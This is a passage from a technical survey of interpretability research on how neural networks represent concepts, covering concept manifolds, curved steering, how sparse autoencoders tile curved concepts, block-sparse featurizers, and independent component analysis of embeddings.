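The high scores in the last column do not show that the large networks store position as magnitude. Their linear subspaces work about as well or better, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that the magnitude-based intervention is flexible enough to imitate them.

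For the small networks the evidence is much stronger. With fixed values for two of the parameters that set the scales, the intervention scored only 21%. The linear search failed on these networks but succeeded on networks of the same size that didn't receive their own output as input, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure. Probes that read the whole sequence in one step, including nonlinear ones, also failed, while a probe that removed one token at a time was almost perfect.

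The memory of a small GRU is still a sum of vectors, so it has the first of Olah's two properties. It lacks the second, because making a token's vector ten times longer moves the token to an earlier position instead of making it more intense. Also, no subspace contains only the token in the second position. The GRUs are therefore a counterexample to the strong version of the linear hypothesis, while the weekday circle is still consistent with it under Olah's definition.

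How much this matters for language models is unclear. The magnitude code appears when the network has too few dimensions to give every combination of token and position its own direction, which would take nearly 300 directions in a 64-dimensional memory. It also only suits information that the network needs in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues think it could also emerge in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, but they didn't test this. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that, in seven language models, the direction of an activation carries most of the information about concepts. Its length mainly affected how stable steering was and what happened downstream. This makes magnitude codes for ordinary concepts less likely, but it is little evidence either way about tasks like remembering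 a list.

### What distances along a curve mean

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, relate the shape of a concept's curve to the structure of the concept. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two. Dates, for example, form a cycle, and the distance between two dates is the number of days between them by the shorter way round. They assume that activations are sums of concepts, each with its own subspace, and that each value *z* has a direction *φ*(*z*) of length one within its concept's subspace. If *φ* is continuous and gives different values different directions, the set of these directions, called a *concept manifold*, has the same topology as the concept. A time line becomes a curve with two ends and a cycle becomes a loop, though either can be bent.

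A second assumption connects distances. For nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions should be a smooth, decreasing function *g* of the squared distance *d*² between the values. Since *g*(0) = 1, this gives

‖*φ*(*z*) − *φ*(*z*′)‖² = 2 − 2*g*(*d*²) ≈ −2*g*′(0) *d*².

A small step in the concept therefore corresponds to a step in the embedding space that is √(−2*g*′(0)) times as long. Because this factor is constant, the length of any path along the manifold is the length of the corresponding path in the concept times the same factor. Straight-line distances in the embedding space don't necessarily scale this way.

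Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to match the number of years between them. When they instead used the logarithm of the number of years before GPT-2's release in 2019, the correlation between distances rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text embedding model, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with ordinary cyclic distance. The evidence for colours on a colour wheel was weaker.

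The logarithmic scale is plausible, since people write much more about recent years, but the researchers chose it after the simpler scale had failed. With enough freedom to choose the distance, researchers can make almost any curve fit. They also had to project the text embeddings onto a few dimensions first, and they acknowledge that the discarded dimensions often had clear structure. The correlations are best read as evidence that a simple distance can describe these curves, not that the models use it.

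The curves also bend through more dimensions than their topology requires. Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra bending helps computation, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of coordinates. If a model stores a value *z* between 0 and 1 on a straight line, any weighted sum can only rise or fall with *z*, so none can peak in the middle. If the model instead stores *z* on the curve (*z*, *z*²), the weighted sum *z* − *z*² peaks at *z* = 0.5.

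### Curves from the statistics of text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive similar shapes from the training data alone. Their theory covers word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. An earlier result had shown that these embeddings come from the largest eigenvectors of a matrix with entries of roughly

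*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ log [ *P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) ],

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the probabilities of the individual words. The entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance predicts.

For months, the entry depends mostly on how many months apart the two are. January and February therefore have about the same entry as June and July. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix like this are always sines and cosines. If *θ* is a month's angle in the year, its embedding (apart from a constant) is

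(*a*₁cos *θ*, *a*₁sin *θ*, *a*₂cos 2*θ*, *a*₂sin 2*θ*, …).

The amplitudes *a*₁, *a*₂, … shrink as the frequency rises. The first two coordinates form a circle and the rest add smaller oscillations, so a two-dimensional plot of the months looks like a circle and a three-dimensional one looks bent.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, whose coordinates are also waves. The theory also explains why linear probes can recover years, latitudes and longitudes from curved representations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more coordinates.

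Karkada and colleagues removed every entry for a pair of months from the co-occurrence matrix for English Wikipedia, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also go with particular times of year, and they carry enough information to reconstruct the calendar. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

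The predicted shapes also match those in language models, but the proofs don't extend to them. Language models adjust a word's representation to its context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalises the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

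Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, relate the circles to superposition. They trained a network to compress and then reconstruct a list of the words, out of 10,000, that appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Interference between words can help the network when the words often appear together, although the usual account of superposition treats interference as an error to be minimised. For example, "December" makes the network reconstruct "Christmas" a little more strongly, which is usually correct. The months again formed a circle in this network.

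This kind of circle depends on a shortage of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. When it had 12, it made them all perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The circle reflects correlations in the data, but it doesn't mean that the network uses the order of the months.

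Other structures exist because the task needs them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another (e.g. Seattle is north-west of Denver). No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to copy, yet the embeddings contained a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it hadn't been trained on with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed them. A plot alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of structure, because both look like an orderly curve or map.

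### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, researchers can move the activation along the curve instead of adding a vector. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B, using simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

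Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any of the concept's values. The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the straight line.

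However, the comparison gives the curve an advantage, because the curve passes through or near the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model would be expected to give those answers. Both methods start and end at the same points, so the choice between them matters only to someone who wants the values in between.

A second experiment avoids the first of these problems. The researchers chose a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the curve in the search. The activations they found were closer to the curve than the straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. The match was much looser for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

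Steering in a straight line can also change a property that the user meant to leave alone. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how a language model represents a normal distribution that it has inferred. It reports that steering the mean from 300 towards 700 in a straight line had made the variance much larger by the time the mean reached 500. Following the curve preserved the variance.

The clearest case is a small model of a video game, because its true factor is known. In the mountain car problem, a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame from the current frame and the driver's action. As with the ball program, one number (the car's horizontal position) determines most of what changes in the picture, but the embeddings of frames at different positions lie along a strongly curved path. Moving an embedding along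 this path made the car drive smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames. Moving it in a straight line made the car blurred or ambiguous before it jumped to its destination. According to *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, the company where much of this work took place, some straight lines also cross the path at an unrelated point, and the car briefly appears at the corresponding position.

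Wurgaft and colleagues needed labels to fit the curve in each experiment, either the correct answer to each question or the car's position in each frame. Finding such a curve without labels is harder, and sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for this, tend to break the curve into many separate directions.

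## What sparse autoencoders do with curved concepts

Each dictionary entry in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a single direction, so no single entry can represent a circle. If the seven weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, an SAE could reconstruct them exactly with two perpendicular directions as axes, or with seven directions, one pointing at each day. The sparsity penalty favours the seven directions, as long as the dictionary has room for them, because each day then activates one entry with strength 1, whereas the absolute values of a day's two coordinates on the axes add up to 1.27 on average.

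### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, analyse this choice with a model of activations that they call the *additive mixture of manifolds*:

*x* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ), summed over the few concepts *i* that are present.

Here *m*ᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept *i*, and *f*ᵢ maps that point into the embedding space. The activation for "It was freezing on Monday" might be a point on a temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle.

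Concepts stored as directions are the special case in which each manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin. Every point on a ray is a strength *z*ᵢ times a fixed vector *a*ᵢ, so when all the manifolds are rays, the formula reduces to the additive version of the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because it defines precisely what it means to recover a manifold, but they don't claim that real networks fit it exactly.

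A manifold can take up more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. One angle specifies a point on a circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions. A helix also needs only one coordinate, but it takes up three dimensions. Below, *k* is the number of dimensions the manifold takes up.

### Capture and tiling

An SAE *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group *G* of at most *k* directions reconstructs all of it:

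‖*x* − Σ *z*ᵢ(*x*)*D*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε* for every *x* on the manifold, summed over *i* in *G*,

where *D*ᵢ is a dictionary direction and *z*ᵢ(*x*) is its strength. An SAE *tiles* the manifold if each direction responds to only one region of it. The two axes capture the weekday circle, and the seven separate directions tile it.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. Some *k* directions in the dictionary must span exactly the subspace that contains the manifold (apart from a constant offset). The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold must be at most some small *λ*. Finally, the dictionary must be *incoherent*, which means that no two of its directions are too similar:

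*μ* = max |*D*ᵢ·*D*ⱼ| < 1/(2*k* − 1), over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*.

An idealised sparse decoder that uses this dictionary then captures the manifold to within a constant times *λ*. For a circle, *μ* must be below 1/3, so any two directions in the dictionary must be more than 70 degrees apart. Without a condition like this, a direction outside the group could replace one inside it, and the decoder might switch between them from one part of the manifold to another.

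The theorem does not imply that training will find such a dictionary. Seven directions spaced evenly around the weekday circle violate the condition, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.62. The idealised decoder also picks directions one at a time and can give them negative strengths, whereas most SAEs compute all the strengths in one step and allow no negative ones. Without negative strengths, two directions can reach only the wedge between them, so an ordinary SAE needs at least three to cover a circle centred on the origin.

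### Shattering, capture and dilution

To see what training does find, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments, made six versions of each and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four of the manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these points. Each SAE kept only the strongest entries of each code, from 3 to 25 depending on the SAE. For each manifold, they selected the few directions that best explained it and measured how much of its variance those directions reconstructed on their own.

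| Regime | Entries kept | Directions that are active along one manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering | Few | Different ones in different regions, rarely two together |
| Capture | An intermediate number | The same small group everywhere |
| Dilution | Many | Many redundant ones, in groups that change gradually and overlap |

The SAE captured the manifolds best when it kept about four entries. Even then, the capture can't have been complete, because spanning four of these manifolds takes 10 or 11 directions on average. The best number of entries also depends on how many concepts are present at once and how many dimensions each takes up, and nobody knows either of these for a real network.

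The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and tested them on concepts that lie on curves in that layer, such as weekdays, years, temperatures and colours. On average, the SAEs showed dilution, meaning that the variance explained kept rising well after the number of directions passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For years, some directions were active once every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade.

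Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same work, describes a direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the temperature curve and a direction for extreme heat that is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone who read them separately would not learn that the model represents temperature on an ordered scale.

### Regrouping the pieces

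To recover the scale, researchers have to work out which directions belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by cosine similarity, which can miss both kinds of group. Two axes that capture a circle are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero, like that of unrelated concepts. If seven directions tile the circle, one for each day, Monday's has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday's but −0.90 with Thursday's.

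Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which directions are active at the same time:

1. They run many activations through the SAE and record whether each direction is active (*s*ᵢ = 1) or not (*s*ᵢ = −1).
2. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to these patterns: *p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ), where the first sum covers every pair of directions.
3. They cluster the directions, treating a large |*J*ᵢⱼ| as a strong link.
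4. They check whether a few dimensions account for most of the variation in each cluster's codes, then plot the activations in the space that the cluster's directions span.

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often direction *i* is active. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two directions tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the state of every other direction is known. In practice, fitting the model means predicting each direction from all the others, with

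log [P(*i* active) / P(*i* inactive)] = 2(*h*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ).

Step 3 ignores the sign of the couplings because directions that tile a manifold belong together even though they exclude one another. The sign still helps identify the regime, since couplings within a group are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution.

The model removes indirect links. For example, directions for snow and for skis may both appear with a direction for winter but have no coupling of their own once the model includes winter. Direct links remain, so if texts about temperature often name a month, directions for temperature and for months may end up in one cluster.

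On the synthetic data, this method recovered the shapes of all eight kinds of manifold. In Llama, it found the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found one the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with four simpler measures, using three directions each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity did not. But the Ising model worked only about as well as counting how often one direction is active when another is. With only nine directions, the comparison supports using co-activation but gives little evidence that the Ising model is worth the extra computation. They call this kind of regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", partly because the mixed couplings under dilution make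 the groups hard to separate.

### Whether the geometry is lost

One could argue that the problem is reading the SAE's directions one at a time, not the SAE itself. Bhalla and colleagues accept much of this. A linear decoder reconstructs the activation from the code, so if the reconstruction is accurate, the code must preserve the geometry. They also found that different SAEs had quite different individual directions but arranged the points of a given manifold in very similar ways.

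We think the reply is right about the information but doesn't show enough, because the original activation preserves the geometry perfectly, and so does any invertible scrambling of it. People train SAEs to separate concepts, but to see the weekday circle in a code, they have to know which of the 32,768 directions belong to the circle. The SAE doesn't provide that grouping, and the statistics used to infer it can be misleading. The reconstruction is also approximate. The SAEs in the main experiments explained at least 85% of the variance in the activations, but the unexplained variance could include much of a concept that contributes little to the total.

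### Dictionary size and curvature

Tiling also uses up dictionary entries, and better methods of interpreting the dictionary can't recover them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing *N* directions among concepts. If each concept is a single direction, it needs only one entry, and a larger dictionary finds rarer concepts. But when a common concept is a manifold, adding another tile to it may reduce the loss more than adding the first direction for a rare concept.

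Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept falls as *i*^−(1+*α*), and the loss on a manifold with *n* tiles falls as *n*^−*β*. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to *N*, the number of directions in the dictionary. If *β* is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)), so the number of concepts found per direction falls towards zero as *N* grows. In one simulation with a single, very common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million directions found only 3 million concepts.

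Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In their experiments, SAEs could use dozens of directions to represent a circle of fixed radius before the loss levelled off. When the radius varied, they stopped adding directions sooner. The radius of GPT-2's weekday circles also varies, so the problem may be milder in practice than in the simulation.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether geometry affects SAEs, using 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated the rate *r* at which reconstruction error falls with dictionary size *n*, assuming that the error is proportional to *n*^−*r*, and measured the geometry of the layer's activations on separate text. In the larger model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in *r* between layers, with error falling more slowly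 where the activations were more curved. Curvature also changes with depth, but depth alone may not explain the result, because geometry predicted the rates of held-out runs of neighbouring layers better than any of the smooth functions of depth they tried.

More curved layers in real models also tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point. To separate the effects of curvature and dimension, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in the rate, and curvature only 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, explaining 51% of the variation, against 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

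This is good evidence that curved activations are harder for SAEs to reconstruct. It is weaker evidence about tiling, because the Gemma measurements were taken over all activations at a layer, not over the manifold of any one concept. The experiments also do not establish that the remaining error would persist in an arbitrarily large dictionary.

### Blocks instead of directions

Another response is to change the unit that the sparsity penalty counts. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of *b* directions and reconstruct an activation as

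*x* ≈ Σ *z*_g *D*_g,

where *D*_g contains the directions of block *g* and *z*_g is a list of *b* numbers. In the simplest version of this *block-sparse featurizer*, only the blocks with the largest ‖*z*_g‖ stay active. With *b* = 1, it is an SAE that allows negative strengths. With *b* = 2, one block can hold the whole weekday circle. Each day then requires one active block, so splitting the circle into seven no longer makes the code sparser. The length of *z*_g gives the strength of the concept, and its direction gives the day.

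On synthetic sums of manifolds, single blocks reconstructed 93–97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This is a minimum test, since the data followed the method's assumptions. The team also overlaps heavily with Bhalla and colleagues, so independent comparisons would be useful.

The true manifolds in a real network are unknown, so Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation of the vision model DINOv3 to a given accuracy. Specifying which entries are active takes fewer bits with blocks. If each block has three directions, choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, whereas choosing the same number of directions individually, 48 of 24,576, takes about 497. Blocks shorten the whole description only if the directions in a block occur together. In the variant that keeps those directions perpendicular, blocks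 of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. In the simplest variant, the best size was between one and three, which is weaker evidence for blocks. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average.

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. These neurons, like SAE directions, each cover part of the circle of orientations, while a single block was active at all of them. As a curve rotated through a full turn, the block's contribution followed waves with one, two and three cycles, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves for the months. The wave with two cycles has the same value when a curve is rotated by half a turn, which would explain why some of the neurons respond to both orientations. In a control that replaced everything except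 the first wave with noise, each of the higher waves accounted for only 0.04%.

Blocks don't always make steering easier. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with SAEs on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers tried to redirect the robot's arm from the object named in the instruction to another one by changing as few features as possible. At the word for the object, changing blocks reproduced 84% of the effect of a full intervention, and changing SAE directions reproduced 82%. At the image tokens, SAE directions reproduced 97% and blocks 85%, even though the SAE used only about 36 directions and the 20 blocks contained about 61.

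Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are the wrong unit for language, where the structure may be hierarchical or change over time. For language models, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides the embedding space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. This works well if an activation belongs to one region, but a sum of a weekday and a temperature may need a separate region for each combination. On the synthetic sums, the method recovered 38% of the variance. After Fel and colleagues changed its decoder to add the contributions of several regions, it recovered 88%.

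Even a block that isolates the right subspace doesn't determine the axes within it. Rotating a block's coordinates, and rotating its directions to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor the length of *z*_g. This hardly matters for a weekday circle, because no axis is special. But a ball's position and colour are always present together, so block sparsity doesn't favour putting them in separate blocks. If they share a block, each of its coordinates may mix position with colour.

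## Linear independent component analysis and what it finds in embeddings

Block sparsity can't separate a ball's position from its colour when both are always present, but independence sometimes can. Linear ICA assumes that the data has the form

*x* = *As*,

where *s* is a list of *n* independent factors and *A* is an unknown invertible matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns. For a trained network, *x* is the embedding minus its mean. The model then amounts to the additive version of the linear representation hypothesis plus two strong assumptions: concepts vary independently of one another, and there are only as many of them as dimensions.

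### Why Gaussian factors stay mixed

The correlations in the data determine only about half of *A*. The matrix has *n*² unknown entries, but the covariance matrix of *x* is symmetric, so it gives only *n*(*n* + 1)/2 equations. The remaining *n*(*n* − 1)/2 unknowns are the angles of a rotation. For a 300-dimensional embedding, there are 44,850 of these angles.

If the factors are Gaussian, nothing else in the data can determine these angles. The density of independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 is proportional to exp(−‖*s*‖²/2), which depends only on the length of *s*. Rotating *s* doesn't change its length, so the rotated factors have the same distribution as the originals and are still independent.

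Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Suppose that rotating two factors by an angle *θ* gives *y*₁ and *y*₂, with *s*₁ = *y*₁cos *θ* − *y*₂sin *θ* and *s*₂ = *y*₁sin *θ* + *y*₂cos *θ*. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are independent, their log density is a function of *y*₁ plus a function of *y*₂, so differentiating it once by each variable gives zero. In terms of the factors' own densities *p*₁ and *p*₂, this means

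sin *θ* cos *θ* [ (log *p*₂)″(*s*₂) − (log *p*₁)″(*s*₁) ] = 0 for all *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Either sin *θ* cos *θ* is zero, or the two second derivatives are equal for every combination of *s*₁ and *s*₂. In the first case, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees and only swaps the factors or flips their signs. In the second case, both derivatives must be constant, and only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative.

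Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the same for any number of factors. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, any linear map that makes the outputs independent recovers the factors up to order and scale. This general result is usually named after Pierre Comon, who published it in 1994, though Darmois and Skitovich had proved the essential part in the 1950s.

### Finding the rotation

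A simple measure of how far a variable *y* with mean zero is from Gaussian is its *excess kurtosis*, E[*y*⁴]/E[*y*²]² − 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for most distributions with heavy tails and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are independent with equal variance, the mixture *s*₁cos *θ* + *s*₂sin *θ* has an excess kurtosis of

*κ*₁cos⁴*θ* + *κ*₂sin⁴*θ*,

where *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ are the values for the two factors.

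| Angle *θ* | Two uniform factors | Two Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (first factor alone) | −1.2 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90° (second factor alone) | −1.2 | 0 |

A search for the most extreme value finds the uniform factors but has nothing to go on with the Gaussian ones.

The outputs *a* = 2*p* + *c* and *b* = *p* + 2*c* mix the ball's position *p* and colour *c*, which we assume are independent and uniform with equal variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, which here give first *a* + *b* = 3(*p* + *c*) and then *a* − *b* = *p* − *c*. These components are uncorrelated, but each still mixes position and colour equally and has an excess kurtosis of −0.6. Rescaling them to the same variance and rotating by 45 degrees recovers *p* and *c*, each with an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

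ICA algorithms follow the same steps in more dimensions. They subtract the mean, *whiten* the data (make the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, usually by PCA), and then rotate it to make each coordinate as non-Gaussian as possible. This works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

FastICA, the most common algorithm, usually measures non-Gaussianity with the average of log cosh *y* instead of kurtosis. Kurtosis can miss a factor that is clearly not Gaussian. For example, a concept that is present in a share *q* of texts and absent from the rest has an excess kurtosis of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) − 6, which is close to zero when *q* is 21%. When *q* is 1%, it is 95. Rare concepts are therefore very far from Gaussian, which is encouraging for using ICA on text.

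### Axes in word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied FastICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings trained on 17 million words of English. They interpreted each axis from the words with the largest values on it. One axis had high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and another for "cars" and "ferrari". The word "ferrari" also had a high value on an axis for Italian things, so two of its 300 coordinates captured much of its meaning.

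To test the axes more systematically, they took the top five words on each axis and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that axis that ranked in the top tenth of some other axis. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five. It was 1.57 for ICA, 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older method of rotating factors. The three versions of the embeddings are rotations of one another, so the distances between words are identical and the scores differ only because the axes select different words. No person judged the words, so the test shows only that the top words on an ICA axis lie close together, not that they share a recognisable meaning.

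ICA also concentrated the information about each word in fewer coordinates than PCA did. When the researchers kept only each word's ten largest coordinates, the ICA version scored 0.90 on analogies about the capitals of common countries, and the PCA version scored 0.37. With all 300 coordinates, both scored 0.97.

More surprisingly, ICA found similar axes in different languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words each, and then used translations to pair up the axes. The translations cannot have created the axes, because ICA processed one language at a time. Paired axes were clearly correlated, while other combinations mostly were not. The pattern was much weaker for PCA. The researchers also matched axes from English word embeddings to those of BERT, a language model, and of several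 image models.

"Universal" overstates how well the axes match across languages. Using the paired axes to translate English words into five other languages gave the right word 19% of the time, compared with less than 1% for PCA and 85% for a linear map fitted to known translations.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, checked how many axes were reproducible. FastICA starts from a random rotation, so they ran it ten times per language and grouped similar components. Of 300 groups, only 118 were highly consistent for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese. They then found 47 sets of matching axes, 26 of which included all three languages. Five people who knew the three languages judged whether matched axes were similar enough, and agreed with one another only modestly. The evidence supports a few dozen shared axes,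 covering subjects such as fishing, religion and war. Some of the others may be noise, because ICA always returns as many components as the user requests, even if the data has fewer factors (*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, 2022).

### Axes in language model activations

Language models give a word a different vector in each context, and ICA picks up some of these differences. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that "shore" had high values on BERT's axis for ships and the sea when it meant the edge of the sea, but a value near zero in the phrase "shore up". The same team's *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) found more than 100 axes common to GloVe word embeddings and four language models, including GPT-2. PCA again revealed no such axes.

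*Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions* (2024), however, reports that PCA's leading axes were better than ICA's for detecting changes in a word's meaning. PCA ranks its axes by variance, whereas ICA has no built-in ranking, so a user who keeps only the first few ICA axes may discard the relevant ones.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) tested ICA much more thoroughly, on every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. ICA has been neglected partly because standard FastICA often fails to converge on such data. With raw GPT-2 activations, it converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han rescaled every activation to length one and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stopped changing, which raised the number to 10. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Random starts may also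 be less of a problem for some embeddings than Li and colleagues' results suggest. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports that eight fits per text embedding model found nearly the same main component each time.

In all three models, projections onto random directions were nearly Gaussian, those onto sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions were less Gaussian, and those onto ICA directions were the least Gaussian. The ICA result only confirms that the algorithm worked, since it looks for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't reward non-Gaussianity.

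Liu and Han then drew 50 components at random from each model and managed to label 142 of the 150, 127 with high confidence. To test a label, they wrote pairs of similar sentences. For example, a component labelled as gaming language scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon and saving one's "ult", but 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about dinner. A second expert repeated this kind of test on the 127 confident labels and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other six. This is good evidence that most components respond to something people can describe. But the audit did not include random or SAE directions, so it doesn't show that ICA is better than the alternatives.

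Many of the labels were also simple, with 54 for individual words and 33 for short phrases. More non-Gaussian components tended to need less preceding text to become active (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so it may favour local patterns over concepts that depend on a whole passage.

Two further tests did compare ICA with public SAEs. In the first, a probe had to classify texts using only a few features, and ICA components did about as well as SAE features and better than PCA components. In the second, the researchers removed the features most associated with one class and measured whether this affected that class's probe more than the others. ICA did better when they removed a small or medium number of features, but with more removed, SAEs matched or beat it. Since both tests score probes, neither shows that the model itself uses the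 components.

ICA and SAEs find directions that only partly match. Most ICA components had a moderately similar SAE direction, but some had none. For one GPT-2 component, the closest SAE direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

### When the assumptions fail

ICA returns axes whether or not its assumptions hold. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measured how independent the axes of word embeddings are. If two components *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ have variance 1 and are independent, the average of *S*ᵢ²*S*ⱼ² is 1. It was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and one about beer, and 0.99 for the dishes axis and one about statesmen and philosophers. The components were uncorrelated in both cases, but words with a large value on the dishes axis were more likely than chance to have a large value on the beer axis too. The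 axes are still easy to interpret, but Comon's theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the model's concepts.

Correlated concepts cause a more direct problem, because whitening forces the outputs to be uncorrelated. If two concepts have a correlation of *ρ*, the average correlation between the concepts and any two uncorrelated outputs is at most (√(1 + *ρ*) + √(1 − *ρ*))/2. This limit is 0.97 for *ρ* = 0.5 and 0.85 for *ρ* = 0.9. Mild correlation may therefore do little harm, but ICA cannot fully separate concepts that nearly always occur together.

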